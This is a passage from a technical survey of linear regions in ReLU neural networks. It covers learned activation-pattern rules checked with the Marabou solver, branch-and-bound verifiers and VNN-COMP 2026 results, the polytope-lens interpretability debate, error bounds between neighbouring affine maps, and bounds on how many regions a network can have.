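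Starting from $(0.5, 2)$ with the property "output at most 0", this procedure drops all the conditions on the second layer of the six-neuron network. It can't drop all the conditions on the first layer, because the output is positive wherever $y$ is negative. It drops the conditions on neuron 1 and then neuron 2, which leaves "neuron 3 off". This result is minimal, meaning that no further condition can be dropped, but it depends on the order in which the procedure tries the neurons. If it had tried neuron 3 first, it would have ended with "neuron 2 on".

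The method fails at the first step if the property doesn't hold throughout the starting region. This happened often when Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (*Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, 2020) tried it on a diabetes classifier with 22 hidden neurons. The training data produced 127 activation patterns, and for 53 of them the predicted class changed within the region.

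They therefore relax the pattern while approximately preserving the map. Suppose that in the starting region the first class beats the second by $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c$. They drop neurons as long as the solver can prove that the true gap stays above $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c - \varepsilon$. The first class then wins wherever the relaxed pattern holds and $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c \ge \varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets them drop more neurons but makes the second condition stricter. With $\varepsilon$ set to half the gap at the starting input, the resulting set contained more training examples than the original method's for 50 of the 127 starting points and the same number for 41.

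### Learning patterns from data

Relaxation calls a solver at every step, which takes more computation than guessing a pattern from data and using the solver to check only the finished guess. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that automates this guess-and-check approach, which the 2019 paper introduced.

The user gives Prophecy a trained network, an output property and a dataset, and picks a layer, usually a fully connected one near the output. Prophecy runs the network on every input and records the layer's activations as on/off states or as numbers. It also labels each input, for example with the class the network predicted.

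Prophecy then trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the activations. Each branching point tests one neuron, so a path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions on neurons. Prophecy keeps the paths whose training inputs all have the same label and turns each into a rule that if the neurons meet these conditions, the output has this property. The rule's support is the number of training inputs on its path. Prophecy tests each rule on held-out data, and can then try to prove the rule with the most support for a given class.

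For the proof, Prophecy uses Marabou, a solver that takes a network with bounds on its inputs, inner neurons and outputs and searches for an input that satisfies all the bounds. To prove that a rule implies class $c$, Prophecy runs Marabou once for each rival class, searching for an input that satisfies the rule but scores higher for the rival than for $c$. If Marabou shows that no such input exists, it has ruled out that rival. Otherwise it either finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

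These queries search only the inputs that satisfy the rule and lie inside a box. Prophecy bounds the box by the smallest and largest values that each pixel and each neuron in the layer takes over the supporting training inputs. The proof doesn't apply to an untested image that satisfies the rule but lies outside the box.

If some rivals remain, Prophecy shrinks the set by fixing the layer's values to those of one supporting input. If the proof still fails, Prophecy fixes the pixels too. This last step is certain to succeed, because it covers a single input that already has the property. The step before it also proves little, because the later layers receive only the fixed values, so every input that produces those values gets the same output. A proof is therefore informative about new activations only if it succeeds in the first round, on the full box.

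Gopinath and colleagues tried the tool on an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. They looked for rules that imply a correct classification and rules that imply a mistake. In the table, a rule's precision is the share of images satisfying it that have the label it predicts, and its recall is the share of images with that label that satisfy it.

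| Rule predicts | Conditions on | Support | Test precision | Test recall | First-round proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified 2 | On/off states, 32-neuron layer | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% | Six of nine rivals ruled out |
| Correctly classified 5 | Values, 10-neuron layer | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% | All nine rivals ruled out |
| Misclassified digit | Values, 32-neuron layer | 54 | 80% | 30% | – |

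The rule for 5 looks much better than the rule for 2, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds, but its layer is probably the output layer, since it has ten neurons, one for each digit. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on all the others. Only the limit for neuron 9, at 2,664, is higher than 2,202.6. If these neurons are the class scores, the rule's conditions already imply that 5 beats the other eight digits, so Marabou only had to prove that 5 also beats 9. Gopinath and colleagues themselves warned in 2019 that a pattern too close to the output can be uninteresting for this reason.

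The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer and covers less than a fifth of the 2s in the test set. Marabou proved that no input in the box is classified as any digit from 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

### Why a learned rule needs a proof

All three rules have 100% precision on the training data, but this is no evidence for them, because Prophecy discards every path that isn't pure. With enough neurons to split on, a decision tree can contain pure paths by chance. On held-out data, about one in 19 of the images that satisfied the rule for 2 was not a correctly classified 2.

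Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to a larger model, CLIP, which matches images with captions, to find rules that predict when it correctly tells cars from trucks. They recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 images. The best rule for correct answers had six conditions, with a precision of 100% on the training images but 66.99% on the test images. The reported support and recall figures imply that the test set had 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones. Picking test images at random would therefore have given a precision of about 67%, so on these figures the rule was no help in predicting which new images CLIP would classify correctly. Gopinath and colleagues still think the rules show potential.

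A solver can determine whether a rule implies the predicted class but, as in the single-region case, not whether that class is correct. The MNIST rules were meant to predict correct classification, but the queries to Marabou only compared class scores. If someone draws a 3 that lies inside the box for the digit 5, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a 5. Likewise, an evaluator can test the rule for misclassified digits on labeled data but can't prove it from the network alone.

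### Splitting only on undecided neurons

Marabou is a complete verifier, which means that, given enough time, it either proves a property for a whole set of inputs or finds a counterexample. Guy Katz and colleagues published its predecessor, Reluplex, in 2017. Reluplex extended a standard algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs. It split the problem into two cases, one with a given neuron on and one with it off, only when it had to.

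Katz and colleagues demonstrated Reluplex on ACAS Xu, where checks took anywhere from seconds to days and some never finished. Partial activation patterns can speed up such checks. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used a pattern at layer 5 to split the proof of a property that had taken Reluplex 31 minutes to prove directly. They proved that every input in the specified range satisfies the pattern, which took two minutes, and that the pattern implies the correct advisory, which took five. An evaluator can reuse the second proof for other properties with the same advisory.

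Most current verifiers use branch and bound. They start by computing a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on each neuron's pre-activation $z$ over the set of inputs in question. If $l \ge 0$, ReLU passes $z$ through unchanged for the whole set, and if $u \le 0$, the neuron is off for the whole set. In either case the verifier doesn't need to split on it. The remaining neurons are undecided, and for these the verifier replaces the ReLU output $h$ with a looser set of linear conditions:

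$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

These conditions allow every value that the neuron can take, along with some that it can't. A bound on the network's output computed from them is therefore valid, but it may be too loose. If the bound is tight enough to prove the property, it proves it for the whole set, however many regions the set contains. If not, the verifier picks an undecided neuron, creates one branch where it is on and one where it is off, and computes new bounds in each.

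Suppose we want to prove that the six-neuron network's output is at most 1 when $x$ and $y$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$. This square contains inputs from all seven activation regions. The first three neurons are undecided, with outputs between 0 and 1. Neuron 4's pre-activation lies between $-2$ and 1. Adding the largest values of $h_4$ and $h_6$ and subtracting the smallest value of $h_5$ gives an upper bound of 2 on the output, $h_4 - h_5 + h_6$. The linear conditions above lower this bound to $4/3$, which is still too high to prove that the output is at most 1.

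The verifier then splits on neuron 2. If neuron 2 is on, $y \ge 0$, so neurons 3 and 6 output zero. The network's output is then $h_4 - h_5$, which is at most 1 because $h_4$ is at most 1 and $h_5$ can't be negative. If neuron 2 is off, neurons 4 and 5 output zero and the network's output is $h_6$, which is also at most 1. These two branches prove the property for seven regions without splitting on neuron 1.

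Each finished branch is a partial pattern with its own proof, and together the branches cover the whole set. A verifier can also split the set of inputs. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) repeatedly cuts a box of inputs in two. It chooses each cut using shadow prices, a by-product of linear programming that shows how fast each neuron's bounds would tighten as a side of the box shrinks. With either kind of split, the bounds become exact once every neuron is decided, because the remaining inputs then lie in a single region and the problem is an ordinary linear program.

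Only undecided neurons add to the combinations of states that can make verification so slow, so difficulty depends on the number of undecided neurons as well as the size of the network. A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewires a network so that more neurons are undecided while the function stays the same, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### What verifiers can now handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bound calculations on a GPU. It solved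 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on a few of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence safety classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
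| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, so that benchmark is no longer hard. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, a network about 10,000 times larger, but some of these change only a single pixel, and a small set of inputs tends to leave few neurons undecided. The image benchmarks mostly test whether a classifier's answer can change when every pixel shifts by a tiny amount. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a simple bound could already handle, so the percentages solved on them understate how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

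Another benchmark used classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of its 60 problems, but the benchmark's designers had chosen many that the tool took more than 100 seconds to solve or failed to solve. On their full set of 60,000 problems, it timed out on 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the evaluation of language models. They label sentences by safety-related categories, such as whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small classifier takes as input. Each problem is to determine whether the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. This was true for 418 boxes and false for 662. The proofs cover only the classifier, so they guarantee nothing about a rewording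 that Sentence-BERT places outside the box.

VNN-COMP also included two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. To verify them, a tool has to bound smooth functions as well as ReLUs. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties tested on these networks. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so it would be unlikely to expose a faulty verifier.

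Faulty verifiers are a concern. The organizers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't yet have to supply evidence that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. Until it is met, most of these results depend on trusting the verifier's code, unlike the certificates with exact multipliers for a single region.

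### Visiting regions one at a time

A verifier could instead go through the regions individually. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that starts in one region and reverses each of its inequalities in turn. A linear program determines whether any input satisfies the changed list of inequalities. If one does, a neighboring region lies across that boundary, and the algorithm adds it to a queue. The algorithm checks the property in each region with the single-region method and stops when it has visited every region in the chosen area.

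In deeper networks, reversing an early neuron's inequality changes the coefficients in later neurons' inequalities. The algorithm therefore finds the regions formed by the first layer, then explores the subdivisions inside each.

Xu and colleagues illustrate a network with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, which form 91 regions in a square. Testing all 20 inequalities in every region would take up to 1,820 linear programs to find each region's neighbors. The amount of computation grows with the number of neuron boundaries that cross the area, even if the property is obvious. Branch and bound can settle an easy property in one step, regardless of the number of regions.

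Traversal gives a more complete answer than branch-and-bound search, which usually stops at the first counterexample. It can list every region where the property fails, along with the affine map that causes the failure. An evaluator can also stop traversal early and keep the proofs for the regions already visited. These advantages matter mostly for small networks with few inputs, since larger networks have too many regions to visit.

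## Treating neighbouring regions with similar maps as one unit

A certificate for one region doesn't cover the region next to it, even if the network applies almost the same map there. If maps change little between neighboring regions, a group of those regions may be a more useful unit than any one of them. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose that the network's basic unit of meaning, which they call a feature, is a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations. "Polytope" is their word for an activation region, usually one in the space of a hidden layer's activations, where the neurons of that layer and later ones set the boundaries.

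### Maps one neuron apart

Two regions that share a boundary usually differ in the state of one neuron. When that neuron switches, the pre-activations of later neurons change continuously, so none of them switches at the same point unless its pre-activation is also zero there. (The six-neuron network is an exception because its weights are so regular that five of its neurons switch at the horizontal axis.) Black and colleagues infer that neighbouring regions apply similar maps, and that the number of neurons in which two patterns differ, the Hamming distance, estimates how far apart the two maps are.

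The exact difference is easy to write down. Suppose neuron $j$ is off in region $A$ and on in region $B$, and all other neurons keep their states. Its pre-activation is the same affine function on both sides, $z_j(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{g}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_j$. Let $\mathbf{u}_j$ be the change in the network's outputs for each unit that neuron $j$ outputs, given the states of the later neurons. Then

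$$W_B - W_A = \mathbf{u}_j \mathbf{g}_j^\top, \qquad \mathbf{b}_B - \mathbf{b}_A = c_j \mathbf{u}_j.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{u}_j \mathbf{g}_j^\top$ has rank one, so a step parallel to the shared boundary has the same effect under both maps, and only the perpendicular part of a step has a different effect. But the rank doesn't limit the size of the difference. Black and colleagues suggest measuring that size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here equals $\|\mathbf{u}_j\| \, \|\mathbf{g}_j\|$.

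Two neurons are enough to show how this can go wrong. Take the network $f(x) = 0.1 \max(0, x) + 100 \max(0, x - 1)$, which has one input and three regions:

| Inputs | Pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ | 00 | $0$ |
| $0 < x \le 1$ | 10 | $0.1x$ |
| $x > 1$ | 11 | $100.1x - 100$ |

Crossing either boundary changes the Hamming distance by one, but the first changes the slope by 0.1 and the second changes it by 100. Black and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the weights of some neurons aren't "unusually large", and in a later forum reply Sharkey agreed that the difference between neighbouring maps "can be arbitrarily large" if nothing bounds the weights. Checking each weight separately isn't enough to rule this out, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged. The relevant quantity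 is the product of the norms of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

Two regions can have the same map even when the Hamming distance between their activation patterns is large. In the six-neuron network, the patterns at $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ differ in five of six neurons, yet the output is $-y$ in both regions. The patterns at $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ differ only in neuron 4, but the maps there, $-y$ and $-x$, are $\sqrt{2}$ apart.

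Hamming distance can also be a poor guide to which regions are near each other in space. With one hidden layer, it counts the neuron boundaries that the segment between two inputs crosses, as *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) explains. In deeper networks, the segment can cross the same neuron's boundary twice, and those two crossings add nothing to the distance. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates two regions that are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region lying between them. For example, let the first layer compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and let three second-layer neurons have pre-activations $1 - |x|$, $1.1 - |x|$ and $1.2 - |x|$. The patterns at $-2$ and $2$ differ in two neurons, but the pattern at $-0.5$ differs from the one at $-2$ in three neurons and from the one at $2$ in five.

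Hamming distance is still quick to compute. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) use it to cluster the training inputs of each class by their patterns in fully connected ReLU networks. They then record the smallest and largest value of each monitored neuron in each cluster, and flag a new input as unfamiliar if too many of its values fall outside these ranges. Such a flag can be useful even if some patterns in a cluster have quite different maps.

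### Three predictions

Black and colleagues were responding to a more common view, that features are directions in activation space. On that view, an activation vector's direction determines what it represents and its length determines how strongly. They raise two problems with this. First, many neurons and directions are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. For instance, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Second, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant can change the prediction, even though the direction stays the same. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

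They derived three predictions from the polytope view and tested them on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small. GPT2-small uses a smooth activation function, so its patterns record which pre-activations are above a threshold and don't mark exact regions.

The first prediction was that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have a single meaning. Black and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the activations of both models and found that most clusters had one meaning, such as a type of animal or an emotional state. For GPT2-small they also clustered the patterns alone, using Hamming distance. One cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https". Clusters from later layers contained decimal points in numbers, references to figures and tables, or different terms for patients in medical trials.

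These clusters show that patterns preserve a lot of information about meaning, even though they discard the sizes of the activations. They are weaker evidence that regions are the right unit. As Black and colleagues point out, any network that computes an approximately smooth function will treat sufficiently close activations alike, which is why nearest-neighbor search works. People also assigned the labels by reading examples, and some labels are loose. For example, one caption describes a cluster as words followed by commas, "or conjunctive pronouns?". Black and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorization to extract 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT2-small. These directions were also largely monosemantic, so at least some directions seem to keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

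The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. To measure density, Black and colleagues divided the Hamming distance between the patterns of two activation vectors by the Euclidean distance between the vectors. Density was lower for same-class image pairs in the trained InceptionV1 ($p = 3.8 \times 10^{-46}$), but not in an untrained copy. The difference grew in layers closer to the output. The researchers had expected this because early layers represent lines and curves that reveal little about an image's class.

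The small $p$-value makes chance a poor explanation, but Black and colleagues describe the difference as small and start the axis of their plot at 80% to make it visible. When they moved gradually from the activations of one image to those of another, they again found only a weak tendency for boundaries to concentrate where the predicted class changed. An evaluator couldn't use such a small difference to decide whether two particular inputs belong together.

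The third prediction was that, if regions determine where a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where a scaled activation vector crosses many boundaries. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the activation vector and the origin. But as they scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, while the predicted class still changed often. They conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range where a direction keeps its meaning.

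The predicted class can change inside a single linear region, without crossing a boundary. Boundary density therefore can't show every place where a network's behavior changes, even if every crossing changed the map by the same amount.

### More regions but a straighter function

None of the three tests measures the distance between maps. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, come closer by measuring how far a network's output departs from a straight line. Take two inputs $\mathbf{x}_0$ and $\mathbf{x}_1$ and let $\mathbf{a}$ be the function that moves steadily from $f(\mathbf{x}_0)$ to $f(\mathbf{x}_1)$ along the segment $\pi$ between them. The absolute deviation of output $k$ is

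$$\int_\pi \big| f^k(\mathbf{x}) - a^k(\mathbf{x}) \big| \, d\mathbf{x}.$$

For a network with several outputs, they combine the deviations into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

Two segments in the six-neuron network show why this differs from counting regions. From $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, -1)$, the input crosses neuron 1's boundary but the output stays at 1, so the deviation is zero. From $(-2, -0.5)$ to $(2, 1.5)$, the output is $-y$, then $0$, then $-x$, then $-y$ again. The straight line between the endpoint values is $-y$ along the whole segment, and in the two middle regions the output differs from that line by up to 0.5, which gives a deviation of about 0.56.

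Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers of increasing width (channels per layer) on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, after giving 20% of the training images wrong labels. They measured region density and deviation along 1,024 closed paths, each connecting a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. Region density rose steadily with width. Deviation rose until a base width of 16, where the network could fit every wrong label and made the most mistakes on test images. In wider networks, up to the standard width of 64, both deviation and test error fell, although the networks still fit all the wrong labels.

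The widest networks thus had the most regions but were straighter than the middle-sized ones. Gamba and colleagues interpret this as neighboring regions becoming more similar, as the grouping view requires. Region density was also an unreliable indicator of deviation in their other experiments. Across several training setups, the rank correlation between the two along the same paths ranged from $-0.15$ to $0.27$. For another classifier, VGG8, training on wrong labels increased deviation on almost every path, while density fell.

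Deviation measures only the changes that affect the output along the chosen path. Two maps can give nearly the same outputs on that path but respond very differently to a step in another direction, so low deviation near the training images doesn't show that the full matrices are close.

Sattelberg and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST and computed the affine map at each training image. For each of the ten outputs, they used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to replace the 60,000 local maps with a small number of cluster centers. To classify a test image, they computed its own map, found the nearest center for each output, and applied those centers to the image. The table gives the test accuracy.

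| Centers per output | Dense | Convolutional | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Even in simple networks, fewer than 1% of the images shared a map with another image, so replacing tens of thousands of maps with a few centers is a large compression. Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that the number of regions isn't a perfect measure of complexity. They make an exception for ResNet-152, which, with ten centers, lost much more of its accuracy than the other networks did.

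The compression is less than it looks, though. Each output chooses its center separately, so ten centers per output allow up to ten billion combinations. Choosing the centers also requires running the original network to get the image's own map, and the choice can contain most of the information about the class. With one center, Inception-v3 did no better than guessing, so its accuracy with ten must depend heavily on which ones are chosen. Even with ten, it made 340 mistakes on 10,000 test images, compared with 92 before. MNIST is also an easy dataset on which a single linear classifier does fairly well, as Sattelberg and colleagues note. K-means groups maps by their coefficients, so regions in the same cluster need not be neighbors.

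In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found areas of similar output that seem much larger than polytopes. They took the activations after the first layer for two prompts, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and ran the remaining layers at 50 points along the way. For prompts with unrelated continuations, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again. Between the two ends, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone had switched sign. Randomly initialized models didn't show these plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. They call their evidence on the size of these areas indirect, since they didn't measure it. But the experiment suggests that most sign changes have little effect on the output, so counting them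 all equally is a poor way to find the few that change it substantially.

### Directions or regions

When Black and colleagues posted their paper on a forum, one commenter objected that transformers should tend to represent features as directions rather than regions. In a transformer, an operation called LayerNorm rescales each activation vector to a roughly fixed length before a layer processes it. The scaling factor depends on everything the vector represents, so the model can't easily control it. Rescaling preserves a feature that is a direction, but it could move the vector out of a region that represents a feature.

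Sharkey accepted that this could push models toward directions, but replied that a network can have both directions and regions. For example, if every boundary passes through the origin, each region extends outward without limit, and a vector stays in its region however much it is scaled. He added that regions matter only for explaining what a perfectly linear model can't, and that LayerNorm doesn't remove the nonlinearity in each layer. The commenter answered that the directions view already allows for nonlinearity, since it holds that nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another. The commenter also pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so this alone doesn't make polytopes a good way to interpret a trained network.

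A follow-up post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, explains that LayerNorm sends a vector and any positive multiple of it to the same point on a sphere, so scaling a vector can't change which map a single MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons inside the transformer) applies to it. But a real activation vector is a sum of many directions, and adding another direction can still move the normalized vector across a region boundary, as the post's author agreed in the comments.

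Black and colleagues similarly argue that even with a complete list of feature directions, we would have to calculate how the active ones interfere when summed to know which neurons turn on. They admit that regions are much harder to work with than directions and say they are "not sure" that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

More recent evidence favors local descriptions, though not ones based on activation patterns. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted up to 32,000 Gaussian distributions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each Gaussian has a center and ten directions of variation that apply only near that center. To steer a model toward a concept, they moved its activations toward one of the centers. This usually worked better than using the global directions found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations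 into features. It typically doubled the score for coherence and match to the concept.

These Gaussians are placed where activations concentrate, regardless of where neurons switch. A Gaussian can cover many polytopes, and the network may apply quite different maps to two activations near its center. The result supports Black and colleagues' claim that meaning is partly local, but it gives no reason to use ReLU boundaries as the edges of a group. It also doesn't help an evaluator who wants a proof, because closeness to a center doesn't bound what the network does.

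### An error bound for similar maps

Similar maps can support a proof only if the evaluator has a bound on how much their outputs differ. For two regions that differ only in neuron $j$, the formulas for $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ give the exact difference at any input $\mathbf{x}$ in $B$:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) - (W_A \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_A) = \mathbf{u}_j\, z_j(\mathbf{x}).$$

The size of this error is $\|\mathbf{u}_j\| \, \|\mathbf{g}_j\|$ multiplied by the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to the boundary of neuron $j$, extended as a flat surface if necessary. The error is zero at the boundary, so even the network with a slope change of 100 has no jump in its output. But at $x = 1.05$, the map from the region before the boundary is wrong by 5.

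To use this in a proof, the evaluator picks a set of inputs covered by $A$ and $B$, finds the largest error $\varepsilon$ that $A$'s map makes in the output of interest on that set, and shows that $A$'s map satisfies the property with a margin of at least $\varepsilon$ on the whole set. In the six-neuron network, suppose $x$ and $y$ both lie between 1 and 1.2. The diagonal divides this square into a part where the output is $-x$ and a part where it is $-y$. The map $-x$ is at most $-1$ on the square, and the two maps differ by at most 0.2, so the output is at most $-0.8$. This proves "output at most $-0.75$" on both parts of the square using one map. It doesn't prove "output at most $-0.9$", although that is also true because the output never exceeds $-1$ on the square.

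For a segment that starts at an input in $A$ and crosses several boundaries, the errors add up. If the segment crosses boundaries at points $\mathbf{p}_1, \dots, \mathbf{p}_m$ before it reaches $\mathbf{x}$, and $\Delta W_i$ is the change in the matrix at $\mathbf{p}_i$, then

$$f(\mathbf{x}) - (W_A \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_A) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta W_i (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}_i), \qquad \text{so the error is at most} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} \|\Delta W_i\| \, \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}_i\|.$$

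Unlike Hamming distance, this sum weights each crossing by how much the map changes there and how far the input moves afterwards, and it counts a boundary twice if the segment crosses it twice.

Like a certificate for one region, the bound is useful mainly for whole sets of inputs. To apply it to a set, the evaluator has to find limits on $\|\Delta W_i\|$ for every neuron that might switch, without visiting every region. These limits can be very loose, because they must allow for the worst combination of later neurons' states. The bound can also be loose because it adds the sizes of changes that may partly cancel in the network.

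Gamba and colleagues' widest networks had more boundaries but less deviation than the middle-sized ones. Either each crossing changed the map by less, or large changes offset each other. Deviation would be low in both cases, but the sum of the norms of these changes would be small only in the first.

Dingliwal and colleagues' method of relaxing a pattern takes cancellation into account, because its solver directly bounds the total error in the gap between two class scores. The resulting group can contain many regions, and its limits depend on how much error the evaluator will accept, regardless of how many neurons differ.

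## How many regions a network has, and why they cannot be listed

An evaluator who could list every region of a network could check a property on all inputs by applying the single-region certificate to each region. This is feasible only for very small networks, mainly because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

The simplest upper limit on the number of regions is the number of possible on/off activation patterns, which is $2^N$ for a network with $N$ hidden neurons. Many of these patterns are geometrically impossible, and tighter limits take this into account.

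### One layer of neurons

With one hidden layer, every neuron's boundary is a hyperplane, so the regions are the pieces into which these hyperplanes cut the input space. When we add a hyperplane, the existing ones cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. In a plane, for example, a twelfth line crosses the other eleven at no more than eleven points, which divide it into at most twelve pieces, so it adds at most twelve regions. Twelve lines therefore make at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 12) = 79$ regions.

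The same argument works in any dimension. For $m$ neurons and $n_0$ inputs, it gives a formula that Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n_0} \binom{m}{i}.$$

For 12 neurons and two inputs, this is $1 + 12 + 66 = 79$ again. The formula gives a maximum, which a layer reaches when its hyperplanes are in general position. In the plane, this means no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. A one-layer network with randomly drawn weights and biases almost always meets this condition and so has the maximum number of regions.

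When neurons far outnumber inputs, the sum is close to $m^{n_0}/n_0!$. When the number of neurons is at most the number of inputs, the sum equals $2^m$, so every on/off string occurs.

### Multiplying regions by folding

Placing the same neurons in several layers can produce many more regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this with the idea of folding. Take one input $x$ and two neurons, and let the next layer subtract one neuron's output from the other's:

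$$t(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 2).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $t$ rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The two neurons fold the interval at its midpoint, so $x = 0.3$ and $x = 1.7$, for example, both give $t = 0.3$. Whatever later layers compute from $t$ appears twice along the input line, the second time as a mirror image.

Two neurons in the next layer can fold the result again by computing $\max(0, 2t) - \max(0, 4t - 2)$. The output rises and falls twice as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, which makes four straight pieces. Every further layer of two neurons doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, while a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

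In a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and three layers of four neurons, each of the first two layers can use two neurons to fold $x$ and two to fold $y$. The first layer folds four squares of the input space onto one, and the second folds that square in four again, so 16 small squares in the input space land on the same square. The last layer's four neurons cut this square along four lines into $1 + 4 + 6 = 11$ pieces. Each of the 16 small squares contains a copy of every piece, which gives 176 regions. A single layer of 12 neurons can make at most 79.

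For $n_0$ inputs and $L$ layers with $n_1, \dots, n_L$ neurons, each layer having at least $n_0$, let $p_l$ be $n_l / n_0$ rounded down. This is the number of neurons that layer $l$ can use to fold each input. The construction yields at least

$$(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_{L-1})^{n_0} \times \sum_{i=0}^{n_0} \binom{n_L}{i}$$

regions. If every layer has $n$ neurons and the number of inputs stays fixed, this grows like $(n/n_0)^{(L-1)n_0}\, n^{n_0}$. A single layer with the same $Ln$ neurons has a number of regions that grows only like $(Ln)^{n_0}$. Depth appears in the exponent of the first expression but only in the base of the second. With two inputs, ten layers of ten neurons can have at least 214 trillion regions, compared with at most 5,051 for one layer of 100.

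In a folded network, two inputs at mirror-image positions reach the last layer with identical values and produce the same output, although they lie in different regions and go through different affine maps. A bound on the output proved for one of the 16 squares therefore holds for the other 15, so a network can have many more regions than different behaviors to check.

### Limits on what depth can add

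Folding shows how many regions a deep network can reach, but other constructions might reach more. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the number is at most

$$\sum_{(j_1, \dots, j_L)} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \binom{n_l}{j_l}.$$

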